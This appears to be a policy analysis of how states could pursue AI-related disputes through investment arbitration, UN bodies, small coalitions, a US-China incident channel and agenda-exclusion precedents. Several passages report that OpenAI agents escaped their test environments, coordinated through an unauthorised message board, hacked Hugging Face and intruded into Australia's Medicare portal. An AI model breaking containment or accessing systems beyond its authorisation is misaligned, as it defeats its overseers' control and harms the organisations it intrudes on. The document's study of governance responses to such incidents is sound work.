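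Wingtech is claiming more than $8 billion from the Netherlands under the investment treaty between the two countries. The amount is well documented, but sources differ on whether arbitration has begun. Wolters Kluwer mentions a notice of arbitration that Wingtech reportedly filed, and The Standard's *Wingtech seeks 8 billion yuan damages in new suit against Nexperia* (2026) says that the company sought arbitration in January 2026 for up to $8 billion. But according to NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* (2026), Wingtech said in May that it "will commence" proceedings. The earlier notice probably opened a period of settlement talks. There is no public sign yet of a registered case or an appointed tribunal, so it is safest to call this an announced claim.

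Two other lawsuits are easy to confuse with it. Wingtech is suing Nexperia in a Guangdong court for 8 billion yuan, a little over $1 billion. In the Netherlands, Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Nexperia China and its own former chief executive for about $2 billion, and has won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

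A Dutch lawyer quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* doubts that Wingtech will get the full sum. The threshold for expropriation is high, and the minister's order applied for only about seven weeks and left the shares with their owner. Losses from the order are also hard to separate from those caused by the court's measures or China's export restrictions. The Netherlands is responsible for the Amsterdam rulings too, because courts are state organs, but arbitrators seldom find a breach in a court decision unless the proceedings were grossly unfair. A claim that the minister acted unfairly or disproportionately seems more promising than an expropriation claim, but would probably bring a smaller award.

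### Could a training pause lead to a claim?

A developer cannot use an investment treaty against its own government, so if the United States paused training at OpenAI, the company would have to go to an American court. Foreign shareholders might have more options. For example, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, and the trade agreement between Singapore and the United States allows investors to bring claims. An American company that trained models in a data centre abroad could sue the host state if a treaty covered the investment, but the United States has no investment treaty with China, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands or the United Arab Emirates.

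Companies can get round gaps in treaty coverage by holding an investment through a subsidiary in a third country, if they set this up early enough. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia announced plain packaging for cigarettes, then sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. The tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse in 2015. An AI company that reorganised after a government announced a training pause would risk the same result.

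A general pause on safety grounds would probably survive a claim. Tribunals accept that a state does not have to compensate investors when it regulates in good faith, without discrimination and for a genuine public purpose. The tribunal in *Methanex v. United States* (2005) rejected on this ground a Canadian company's claim over California's ban on a petrol additive, and Uruguay defeated Philip Morris in 2016 over health warnings on cigarette packets. The *Methanex* tribunal made an exception where the government had given the investor a specific promise. That exception could matter a great deal for AI, because governments compete for data centres with assurances about permits and electricity. A ministry that may later want to stop a training run should reserve the right to do so in any contract containing such assurances.

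Even a defensible safety measure can be expensive for the state that adopts it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations by 2022. The Swedish utility Vattenfall claimed about €4.7 billion under an energy treaty. In 2021 Germany settled and paid it about €1.4 billion, partly because the German constitutional court had found the existing compensation inadequate. No tribunal had ruled that the closure was unlawful. A permanent ban on large training runs would raise a similar question of compensation for data centres that companies had built solely for those runs.

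A company's claim over a refused licence depends mainly on when and why the government refused it. Many treaties protect only investments that already exist, so a company that never received permission to build has little to claim. Refusing to renew a licence is riskier for the government. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), a Spanish company won about $5.5 million because Mexico had refused to renew the permit for its hazardous waste site. The tribunal found that the main reason for the refusal was local political opposition rather than a serious danger to health or the environment. An AI regulator that withdrew a licence after a public outcry would need test results or incident reports to show that it had acted mainly for safety reasons.

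Security arguments protect governments less reliably in investment law than in trade law, since many older investment treaties have no security exception. Huawei filed a claim against Sweden in 2022 after Sweden's telecoms regulator kept its equipment out of 5G networks. Even where a treaty has an exception, a tribunal may apply it to only part of what the government did. India cancelled a contract for satellite capacity in 2011, saying it needed the radio spectrum for its armed forces and other public uses. In 2016 the arbitrators in *CC/Devas v. India* accepted the security defence for the 60 per cent of the spectrum that they thought the military needed, and found that India had expropriated the rest. A government that took over a foreign company's AI data centre for defence work and then rented part of it to civilian customers might have to compensate the company for that part.

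## The UN Security Council, the General Assembly and smaller groups of states

Political bodies can take up a dispute even if the respondent has never accepted a court's jurisdiction. Every UN member accepted the Security Council's powers when it joined, so neither the United States nor China can stop the Council from discussing a complaint against it. However, either can veto most of the actions the Council might then take. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

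### Complaints to the Security Council

Any UN member can write to the Council about a dispute that might endanger peace. Putting the matter on the agenda takes nine of the fifteen votes, and no permanent member can veto this step because it is procedural. In September 2006 the Council voted ten to four to take up the situation in Myanmar, with China and Russia among the four against. Four months later they vetoed a resolution on it, arguing that Myanmar's internal affairs did not threaten international peace.

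Under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, the Council can investigate a dispute and recommend a way to settle it or the terms of a settlement. Britain brought its complaint about mines in the Corfu Channel to the Council. In March 1947 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution finding that Albania must have known about the minefield. In April the Council recommended that the two states take the case to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Britain then argued that this recommendation obliged Albania to appear. Seven judges rejected that argument in a separate opinion, and the Court relied instead on a letter in which Albania had accepted its jurisdiction. Similarly, a Council recommendation to arbitrate over an AI agent's intrusion would put pressure on the developer's home state, but that state would still have to agree to arbitration.

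The Council's power to investigate could suit AI incidents, where the two sides may disagree mainly about what happened. In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up a team from the UN and the chemical weapons watchdog OPCW to establish who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. In late 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three draft resolutions that would have extended the team's mandate, and it had to close. A similar team could trace an AI agent through server logs if the states hosting the servers cooperated, but it would last only as long as the permanent members tolerated its findings. In 1959 the Council avoided a Soviet veto of an inquiry in Laos by treating the appointment of a subcommittee as procedural, but it has not done this regularly.

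### The duty to abstain

Article 27(3) of the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from Chapter VI votes. The rule is meant to stop states from judging their own cases. Britain stayed out of the vote on the Corfu Channel recommendation. Argentina did the same in 1960, when the Council considered its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. Clear examples since then are hard to find.

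Governments usually avoid the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting by calling the matter a "situation" instead of a dispute, or by placing the resolution under Chapter VII, where the rule doesn't apply. Within a day of Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the Council demanded that Argentina withdraw. Panama asked why Britain was voting, and Britain replied that the resolution came under Chapter VII. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Norway said that Russia should have abstained, but the veto stood.

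A claimant in an AI dispute should still invoke the abstention rule. If Australia asked for an investigation of the OpenAI agent that got into its Medicare portal, the United States would have to abstain or explain publicly why it was voting. Its vote would be harder to justify if the two governments had already exchanged diplomatic notes establishing a legal dispute. But no judge supervises the Council's voting, so compliance depends on how much embarrassment the respondent is willing to bear. The rule also doesn't cover a request to enforce an ICJ judgment, because that power lies outside Chapter VI.

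### Orders under Chapter VII

The Council can give orders only after it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It interprets "threat" broadly. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace, although no state had attacked another. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control could qualify as a threat by similar reasoning.

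The Council could model an order about AI on Resolution 1540, which it adopted in April 2004. That resolution obliges every state to pass laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could oblige every state to license large training runs, or to make developers report when an agent gets out of a test environment. The order would bind states, which would then have to impose it on their companies. In 2004 India objected that fifteen governments were legislating for everyone else, and an AI resolution would attract the same complaint.

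The nearest precedent for an order to stop a training run is the Security Council's July 2006 order that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. Iran refused, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Iran continued to enrich through several further rounds of sanctions, until it accepted limits in a 2015 deal with six powers. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no veto. If a company began a dangerous training run in a small state's data centre, the United States and China might agree to order a halt, but neither would vote for an order against a run in its own country. Chapter VII is therefore of almost no use for training disputes between the two leading AI powers.

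### What the General Assembly can do

The Assembly can recommend how states should settle a dispute. Article 12 of the Charter bars it from making recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling, but the ICJ accepted in 2004 that the two bodies increasingly deal with the same matter in parallel. Under the 1950 resolution *Uniting for Peace*, the Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures if a veto blocks the Council. Since April 2022 the Assembly has also held a debate within ten working days of every veto, so other states would have a chance to respond if a permanent member vetoed a resolution on AI.

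| Aim | Votes needed | Can a permanent member veto it? |
|---|---|---|
| Put a dispute on the Council's agenda | 9 of 15 | No |
| Investigation or recommendation under Chapter VI | 9 of 15, parties to the dispute abstaining | Yes, unless it is a party and respects the duty to abstain |
| Order under Chapter VII | 9 of 15 | Yes |
| Emergency session of the Assembly | 9 of 15 Council members, or a majority of UN members | No |
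| Assembly recommendation on peace and security | Two thirds of votes cast | No |

The effect of the Assembly's recommendations depends on who backs them. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Council resolutions on their attack on Egypt, so the Assembly met in emergency session and called for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Both countries withdrew by the end of the year, largely because the United States put financial pressure on them. Russia did not comply when 141 states voted in March 2022 to demand that it leave Ukraine.

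The Assembly has twice asked states to stop using a technology, with different results. In December 1991 it called for a worldwide moratorium by the end of 1992 on large high-seas driftnets, which trapped dolphins and turtles. The main fishing nations largely complied, and an American law that threatened import bans gave them a reason to comply. In March 2005 the Assembly urged states to ban human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity. The declaration passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and the United Kingdom, which had voted against it, carried on with research cloning. If the Assembly called for a moratorium on frontier AI training, states that opposed it would likewise carry on unless the United States, or another state that controls essential chips or machines, was prepared to enforce it.

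Evidence may be the most practical thing the Assembly can offer a claimant. In December 2016, with the Council deadlocked over Syria, the Assembly voted 105 to 15 to set up a body to collect and preserve evidence of crimes there. It could set up a similar body for AI incidents, but that body would need the host state's permission to enter a data centre. The Assembly's existing AI bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, cannot rule on complaints, but the panel has begun to document incidents. In September 2026 it described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A claimant could use an account like this to show that such risks were foreseeable.

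### The Council's meeting on frontier AI

The Security Council held no formal meeting on AI until Britain called one in July 2023, and the United States called the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held a high-level meeting in September 2025, where Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, argued that the only way forward was "resilience", the United Nations reported. France, which held the Council's presidency, convened ministers again on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, describes this as the first meeting to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion by OpenAI's agent.

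France argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry more accessible. The argument is strong for biology and chemistry, because the Council has treated private access to biological and chemical weapons as a threat to peace since Resolution 1540. It is weaker for loss of control, which need not involve weapons or an attacker. The Ebola resolution would be the better precedent for that risk.

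The American delegate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, and since July 2025 it has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. The two countries probably disagree less about disputes than these positions suggest. China can support a UN role with little risk to its own developers, because it can veto any Council order that would restrict them.

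The industry's leaders asked governments to take more control. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that international cooperation would be necessary, even between rivals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked, also spoke. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called the dangers "real and imminent" and said that no Council member could contain the threat alone.

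The meeting was a briefing, where members make speeches but do not vote, and there is no public record of a resolution or presidential statement afterwards. No state accused another, which is the kind of complaint the Council was built to handle. Australia could have made such a complaint, but it would have had to accuse an ally.

### Who should be in the room

A claimant choosing a political forum also chooses which states will take part. In a universal body such as the General Assembly, a state without chips or laboratories can at least confront those that have them. Interest in doing so has grown fast. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's 2026 general debate, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. States are also more likely to respect rules they helped to write. If a small group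 agreed on what a careful government must require of its developers, a court would have little reason to hold other states to that standard. A standard the Assembly adopted by a large majority would carry more weight as evidence of what states accept as law.

This breadth makes universal bodies slow and their texts vague. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that many of the UN's procedures date from the age of telegrams and cannot keep up with threats that move at the speed of algorithms. This criticism is fair of the Assembly's negotiations. It is less fair of the Council, which responded to the Falklands invasion in one day and is slow mainly when a permanent member wants it to be.

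Small groups of states can work faster and keep secrets, which matters because few governments would describe an unpatched flaw in a frontier model to all 193 UN members. They can also bring together the states whose cooperation matters most. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using material from civilian programmes, seven supplier countries met privately in London and agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which India still has not been able to join. A group of the countries that make advanced chips and chip-making machines could similarly restrict a reckless developer's supply. But the group would be a party to the dispute, and the state that lost its supply would be unlikely to accept it as a judge.

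Membership of an AI supply group would itself cause a dispute, because Taiwan makes most of the chips and China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) includes both China and Taiwan, along with the United States, Japan and South Korea. It does not include the Netherlands, whose chip-making machines such a group would need to control.

A small group can also negotiate a settlement and then take it to a universal body. Iran, Germany and the five permanent members of the Council negotiated the 2015 Iran deal, and the Council then endorsed it in a resolution that contained binding terms. This sequence is promising for an AI dispute between states that matter to the permanent members but are not permanent members themselves. If the United States or China is a party, the negotiation becomes much the same as direct talks between the two.

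### A direct line between Washington and Beijing

The case for a bilateral channel is that the American and Chinese governments have authority over most frontier developers and can act without waiting for anyone else. Suppose an American company's agent began to interfere with a Chinese power grid. Beijing would need to know within minutes whether this was an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an article in which the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not deliberate.

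Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but didn't formalise it. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Bessent did not explain how the system would work. Days later, at their Washington summit, the presidents agreed to the dialogue and to a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

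U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no second round followed. The September talks, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes as the countries' first AI dialogue, were the first only under this arrangement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency, and this history supports that argument. The paper also notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

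### What the November talks produced

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and to create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

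Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

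Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he referred at one point to any military decision and at another only to "major" operations. The difference would matter a great deal if one state accused the other of breaking the promise. There is no agreed text to consult, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. An oral agreement can legally bind states, but a claimant would have to prove what the presidents said and that they meant it as a legal commitment.

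The dialogue was due to meet again on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There is no public report that the meeting took place. The newspaper also says officials were preparing the meeting within the two countries' trade consultations, which Bessent and He lead. This gives the dialogue access to people close to both presidents, but the same officials bargain over tariffs and chips. A government angry about export controls might therefore be slow to answer a question about a rogue agent.

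### What a working channel would need

Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says one likely trigger for an alert would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents to them. They would then need an agreed threshold for alerts and some technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher bar of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks, and wants anything involving the control of nuclear weapons to reach both leaders quickly.

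The channel's usefulness for disputes depends on the threshold for alerts. Under Chan's test, the OpenAI agent's visit to the Australian portal might not have led to an alert if the victim had been China, even though a government could easily mistake such an intrusion for espionage. Triolo's test would have required an alert, but it might also produce so many that officials stopped reading them. A reasonable compromise would be to require an alert for every intrusion into a government network or essential service, whatever the damage, and to set a harm threshold for everything else.

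Two Cold War agreements could serve as models for the duty and the staff. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The state that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, with staff on duty around the clock. Like the 1971 agreement, an AI version would need a duty to shut down or contain the agent as well as to report it.

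Experience with China gives less reason for confidence. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach their counterparts by telephone. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A 2015 agreement on cybercrime went further than a telephone line. Each government promised to respond promptly to the other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity, ministers were to review the responses, and the two sides could use a hotline if a request caused problems. The ministers met several times, but by 2018 the United States was accusing China of breaking its promise not to steal trade secrets online, and the agreement had no procedure for deciding whether the accusation was true.

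The AI channel has the same gap. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying the output of American models on a large scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. The Straits Times reports that George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group thinks future meetings could address such sensitive issues once the two sides trust each other more. Until then, both governments can restate their positions in the dialogue. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, suspects that the September results are already close to the most the relationship allows.

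Even so, an alert could affect a later legal claim. If the United States warned China that an agent on Chinese servers was attacking an American hospital, the warning would be evidence in a due diligence case that China knew about the attack. An alert about a government's own developer would be riskier for the sender, because the recipient could quote it as an admission. Governments will report more if they first agree that sending an alert does not mean accepting liability. They might also limit the use of alerts as evidence, but victims would then lose some of the proof they need.

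Third states get little from these arrangements. Australia, for example, has no seat in the dialogue and no right to an alert, and it cannot make Washington and Beijing discuss its complaint. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared release requirements would also protect other countries and might in time give their lawyers a standard to cite, but only the two governments would set the requirements.

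### One AI organisation or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, environmental and other institutions to assess whether AI needs a central organisation. They thought a well-designed central body could be better than many scattered ones, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation. Most of their considerations concern how states make rules, and apply rather differently to settling disputes.

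Their main argument for centralisation is political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has so much authority that governments have hesitated to put trade restrictions into environmental treaties, for fear of breaking its rules. But that authority came from compulsory dispute settlement, not from size. A world AI organisation that all states could join without accepting compulsory dispute settlement would be a large forum for discussion without the WTO's authority.

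A central body would also be more efficient, because governments with few diplomats cannot follow dozens of AI meetings. This would mostly help discussion, but it would also somewhat help a small state with a claim, which would know where to file and might get legal help from the secretariat.

One argument that Cihon and his co-authors make against centralisation is that large bodies are slow and brittle. They note that the trade talks of 1947 took eight months with 19 countries, while a later round with 125 parties took 91 months. Slow rule-making is less of a problem for settling disputes than it seems, because a tribunal can rule quickly once states have set it up. Brittleness is the more serious objection, as the American block on WTO appeals shows. If every AI dispute went to one organisation, a single determined member might be able to close the only forum.

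They also describe a choice between breadth and depth, in which strict rules keep states out and weak rules achieve little. A strict agreement without the United States or China gives a tribunal no jurisdiction over the states that matter most, while a weak agreement that includes both may contain no obligation precise enough to break. Depth is the better starting point for settling disputes, because a narrow promise between the right states, such as a duty to report escaped agents, gives a tribunal something to decide.

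Fragmentation encourages forum shopping, which a central body might deter. This is less of a concern in frontier AI than in trade, because claimants have few forums to choose from. Forum shopping can also sometimes help. When talks on landmines in an existing UN forum produced only modest limits, Canada and like-minded states negotiated separately and concluded a complete ban in 1997. But the main military powers did not join, so the treaty did not bind them.

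Several later proposals have abandoned the idea of a single organisation. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment), expect a "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions with different tasks. Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings), defend a distributed network on the grounds that governments, standards bodies and technical institutes can adapt to the technology faster than one organisation could. Both papers describe well how knowledge about AI safety spreads. A network can agree on how to test a model, and a court could later treat that test as the minimum a careful state should require. But a network cannot make an unwilling government answer a complaint, and dividing tasks among institutions can leave nobody responsible for a dispute.

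Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* that rivalry between the great powers and the troubles of existing international institutions make a strong new central body unlikely. They would rather strengthen the weak set of institutions already in place. Kratsios's speech to the Security Council two years later supports their forecast. Their remedy would help settle disputes only if it added provisions that most AI forums now lack, such as a right to investigate a member's complaint, a deadline for the accused government to reply, or consent in advance to arbitration. States could add any of these to an existing body without first agreeing on a world AI organisation, and even one would help a claimant more than a new organisation alone.

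## How older international bodies fared when they kept divisive disputes off their agenda

Governments may refuse to join a forum that could rule on the matters they care about most, or may leave it later. To avoid this, the founders of some international bodies have used agenda exclusion, a rule or practice of leaving divisive subjects out of a forum's work. Scholars have argued since the 1940s about whether this helps. Several bodies have now either excluded such subjects or kept them on the agenda for decades, so there is some evidence to test the theories.

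### The argument for leaving disputes out

The classic argument for keeping divisive disputes off an international body's agenda comes from David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist who worked in London and Princeton. He published the pamphlet *A Working Peace System* in 1943, when many British and American intellectuals hoped to prevent another war by uniting the democracies, or the whole world, in a federation. Rosenboim (2013) explains in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* that Mitrany had little faith in legal pacts, because states cared more about their immediate interests than about enforcing the rules. He thought this was largely why the League of Nations had failed.

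Mitrany's alternative is called functionalism. States start with a practical need that none of them can meet alone, such as cross-border transport or currency exchange, and set up an agency with only the powers needed to meet it. The members don't have to agree on borders, ideology or a constitution, so the agency is easier to create and accept than a federation. As such agencies multiply, people get used to working across borders, and Mitrany hoped this would eventually "make frontiers meaningless". His ideas influenced the UN's social and economic agencies.

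Someone who favors keeping divisive disputes off the agenda today might point out that two navies can agree on radio signals and safe distances without agreeing on who owns the sea. If ownership were on the agenda, one of them would probably refuse to attend, and their ships would be more likely to collide.

*Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French reassessment of Mitrany, argues that he believed too strongly in the power of common needs and ended up suggesting that experts could resolve political conflicts by debate. This is a fair criticism of his long-term hope, but it applies less to his more modest claim that states can cooperate on a narrow task while remaining rivals in everything else.

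### The argument for putting them in

Critics of keeping divisive disputes off the agenda reply that this excludes the problems that most need a forum. A dispute over territory or weapons continues whether or not diplomats discuss it, and if every international body avoids the subject, governments have nowhere to take it in a crisis.

Excluding disputes also leaves states with less to trade. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, applied the economics of exchange to diplomacy. Suppose state A wants the right to inspect state B's laboratories, which would leave A better off by 5 and B worse off by 2. B wants A to lower its tariffs, which would leave B better off by 5 and A worse off by 2. If they negotiate the two proposals separately, both fail because each would leave one state worse off. If they link the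 proposals, each state gains 3 overall, so an agreement becomes possible.

Linkage can also be a form of pressure. Tollison and Willett observed that most of the well-known proposals for it seemed to come from states that wanted to use their strength in one field to win in another. President Nixon, for example, linked the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945, to limits on Japan's textile exports. Japan agreed to the limits under this pressure but had little reason to like them.

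Sebenius (1983) showed in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can create or enlarge the range of possible agreements, but can also shrink or destroy it. In the example above, suppose A insists on adding a border claim that would leave B 10 worse off. B would then lose 7 overall and refuse the package, although it would have accepted the deal on inspections and tariffs alone. Dropping the border claim would make that deal possible again. Larger packages are also harder to negotiate, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that early work on linkage stressed these transaction costs.

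Sebenius's analysis therefore supports both camps, depending on the issue. A government should want a divisive issue on the agenda if the other side would offer something in return for a concession on it, and off the agenda if neither side would give way for anything the other could realistically offer.

Some systematic evidence shows that linking issues can help negotiators reach agreement. The political scientist Paul Poast compared successful and failed European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 and found that offers to include trade substantially raised the chance of agreement. But those states were looking for allies rather than trying to settle a dispute. No comparable study of keeping disputes off the agenda is known, so the evidence for that approach comes mainly from individual cases.

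### Three techniques and four measures

States can keep a dispute out of a forum in three ways, which have different effects:

- They can bar the subject from the body's mandate. Members may then not discuss it there, but they remain free to pursue it by any means elsewhere.
- They can freeze their legal claims. Each state keeps its position, and all agree that nothing they do in the meantime will make anyone's position stronger or weaker.
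- They can refer the dispute to another body. The subject stays open for negotiation, but progress depends on whether the other body can achieve anything.

Whether a body works better when it keeps divisive disputes off its agenda depends on how success is measured. The most useful measures are who takes part, what the members decide, whether the body survives a crisis, and whether the underlying problem shrinks. A body can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it may survive because it makes no decisions that anyone objects to.

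### Antarctica: freezing the claims

By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In February 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that was trying to land. Britain took Argentina and Chile to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but neither accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and the Court removed both cases from its list the next year.

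The seven claimants and five other states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then chose to freeze the dispute. They signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, and it took effect in June 1961. Under Article IV, as printed in FCDO's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), a state that joins does not give up its claim or recognise anyone else's. No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim.

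This last rule is probably the most important, because it let rivals ignore each other's research stations or even share them. Otherwise, every new station would have strengthened its owner's case, and rivals would have had to protest or build stations of their own.

The Antarctic Treaty covers security directly. Article I prohibits military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and Article V prohibits nuclear explosions. Under Article VII, the states that take part in decisions can send observers to inspect any station at any time. The treaty set aside only the question of who owns the land. It is therefore good evidence for freezing a legal claim but poor evidence for keeping security out of a forum.

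The Antarctic Treaty has grown from 12 member states to 58, of which 29 can vote on decisions. In the first few decades, these states agreed on conventions for seals in 1972 and marine life in 1980, and banned mining in 1991. Antarctic specialist Alan Hemmings told The Listener that a new part of the treaty system used to appear about once a decade. He thinks states should by now have agreed on similar conventions for tourism and for the commercial use of Antarctic organisms. Tourism measures from 2004 have still not taken effect because too few countries have implemented them.

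Part of the problem is the decision rule. The Wilson Center explains that members do not normally vote, and that one representative can block a decision by saying that their government does not support it. At the annual meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026). The meeting also failed to give Canada, Belarus and Turkey a vote, as *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* reports. Members of a related commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean failed to agree on a new marine protected area for the tenth year running (Heath (2026), *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). Freezing the territorial claims could not prevent other subjects from becoming divisive.

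The Antarctic Treaty has done well in crises. In June 1982, as Argentina and Britain were ending their war over the Falkland Islands, both sent delegates to New Zealand for talks on Antarctic minerals. The islands lie north of the treaty area, which helped. At the Hiroshima meeting, Ukraine accused Russia of detaining a Ukrainian scientist and demanded the scientist's release. Russia disputed this, but the eleven-day session continued.

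The dispute over territory in Antarctica has not shrunk. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that none of the seven states has renounced its claim, while the United States and Russia say they have a right to make their own. But the shooting stopped, and scientists have been able to work there for more than sixty years without settling who owns the land.

Some governments use research programmes to compete with each other inside the Antarctic Treaty system, according to Parliament of Australia (2021). Others seem to be losing interest. The Strategist reports that the United States submitted four working papers, which states use to propose decisions, in 2024 and none in 2025. Researchers who measured how well the annual meetings perform see an overall decline, according to SAEF's *Shift in Antarctic decision-making concerns researchers*. An agreement to set a dispute aside can evidently last much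 longer than the members' interest in cooperating.

### The Arctic Council: barring military security

Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States founded the Arctic Council in Ottawa in September 1996. A footnote in the founding declaration bars the Council from dealing with military security, largely because the United States insisted on it. The Council works by consensus on the environment and sustainable development. Six organisations of Indigenous peoples take part as permanent participants, and thirteen states from outside the region, including China, Japan and India, have become observers.

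The eight states used the Council to negotiate three binding agreements, on search and rescue in 2011, oil spills in 2013 and scientific cooperation in 2017. These were the kind of practical tasks Mitrany had in mind. The states could agree on which country should look for a missing ship without discussing military matters.

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 allows an unusually clear comparison, because the eight Arctic Council states also had a separate forum for military matters, where their chiefs of defence met in 2012 and 2013. After the annexation, the Western states stopped meeting Russia there, but the Arctic Council carried on and concluded the science agreement three years later. Keeping military security off the Council's agenda very probably helped.

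Keeping divisive disputes off the agenda did not help the Arctic Council enough in 2022. On 3 March, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the other seven members announced that they would stop attending the Council's meetings, which Russia was then chairing. In June the seven resumed some projects without Russia. Norway took over as chair in May 2023, and in February 2024 all eight states agreed to hold working group meetings again, by video. In the meantime, scientists had lost access to much of the permafrost and wildlife data from Russia, which has about half of the Arctic coastline.

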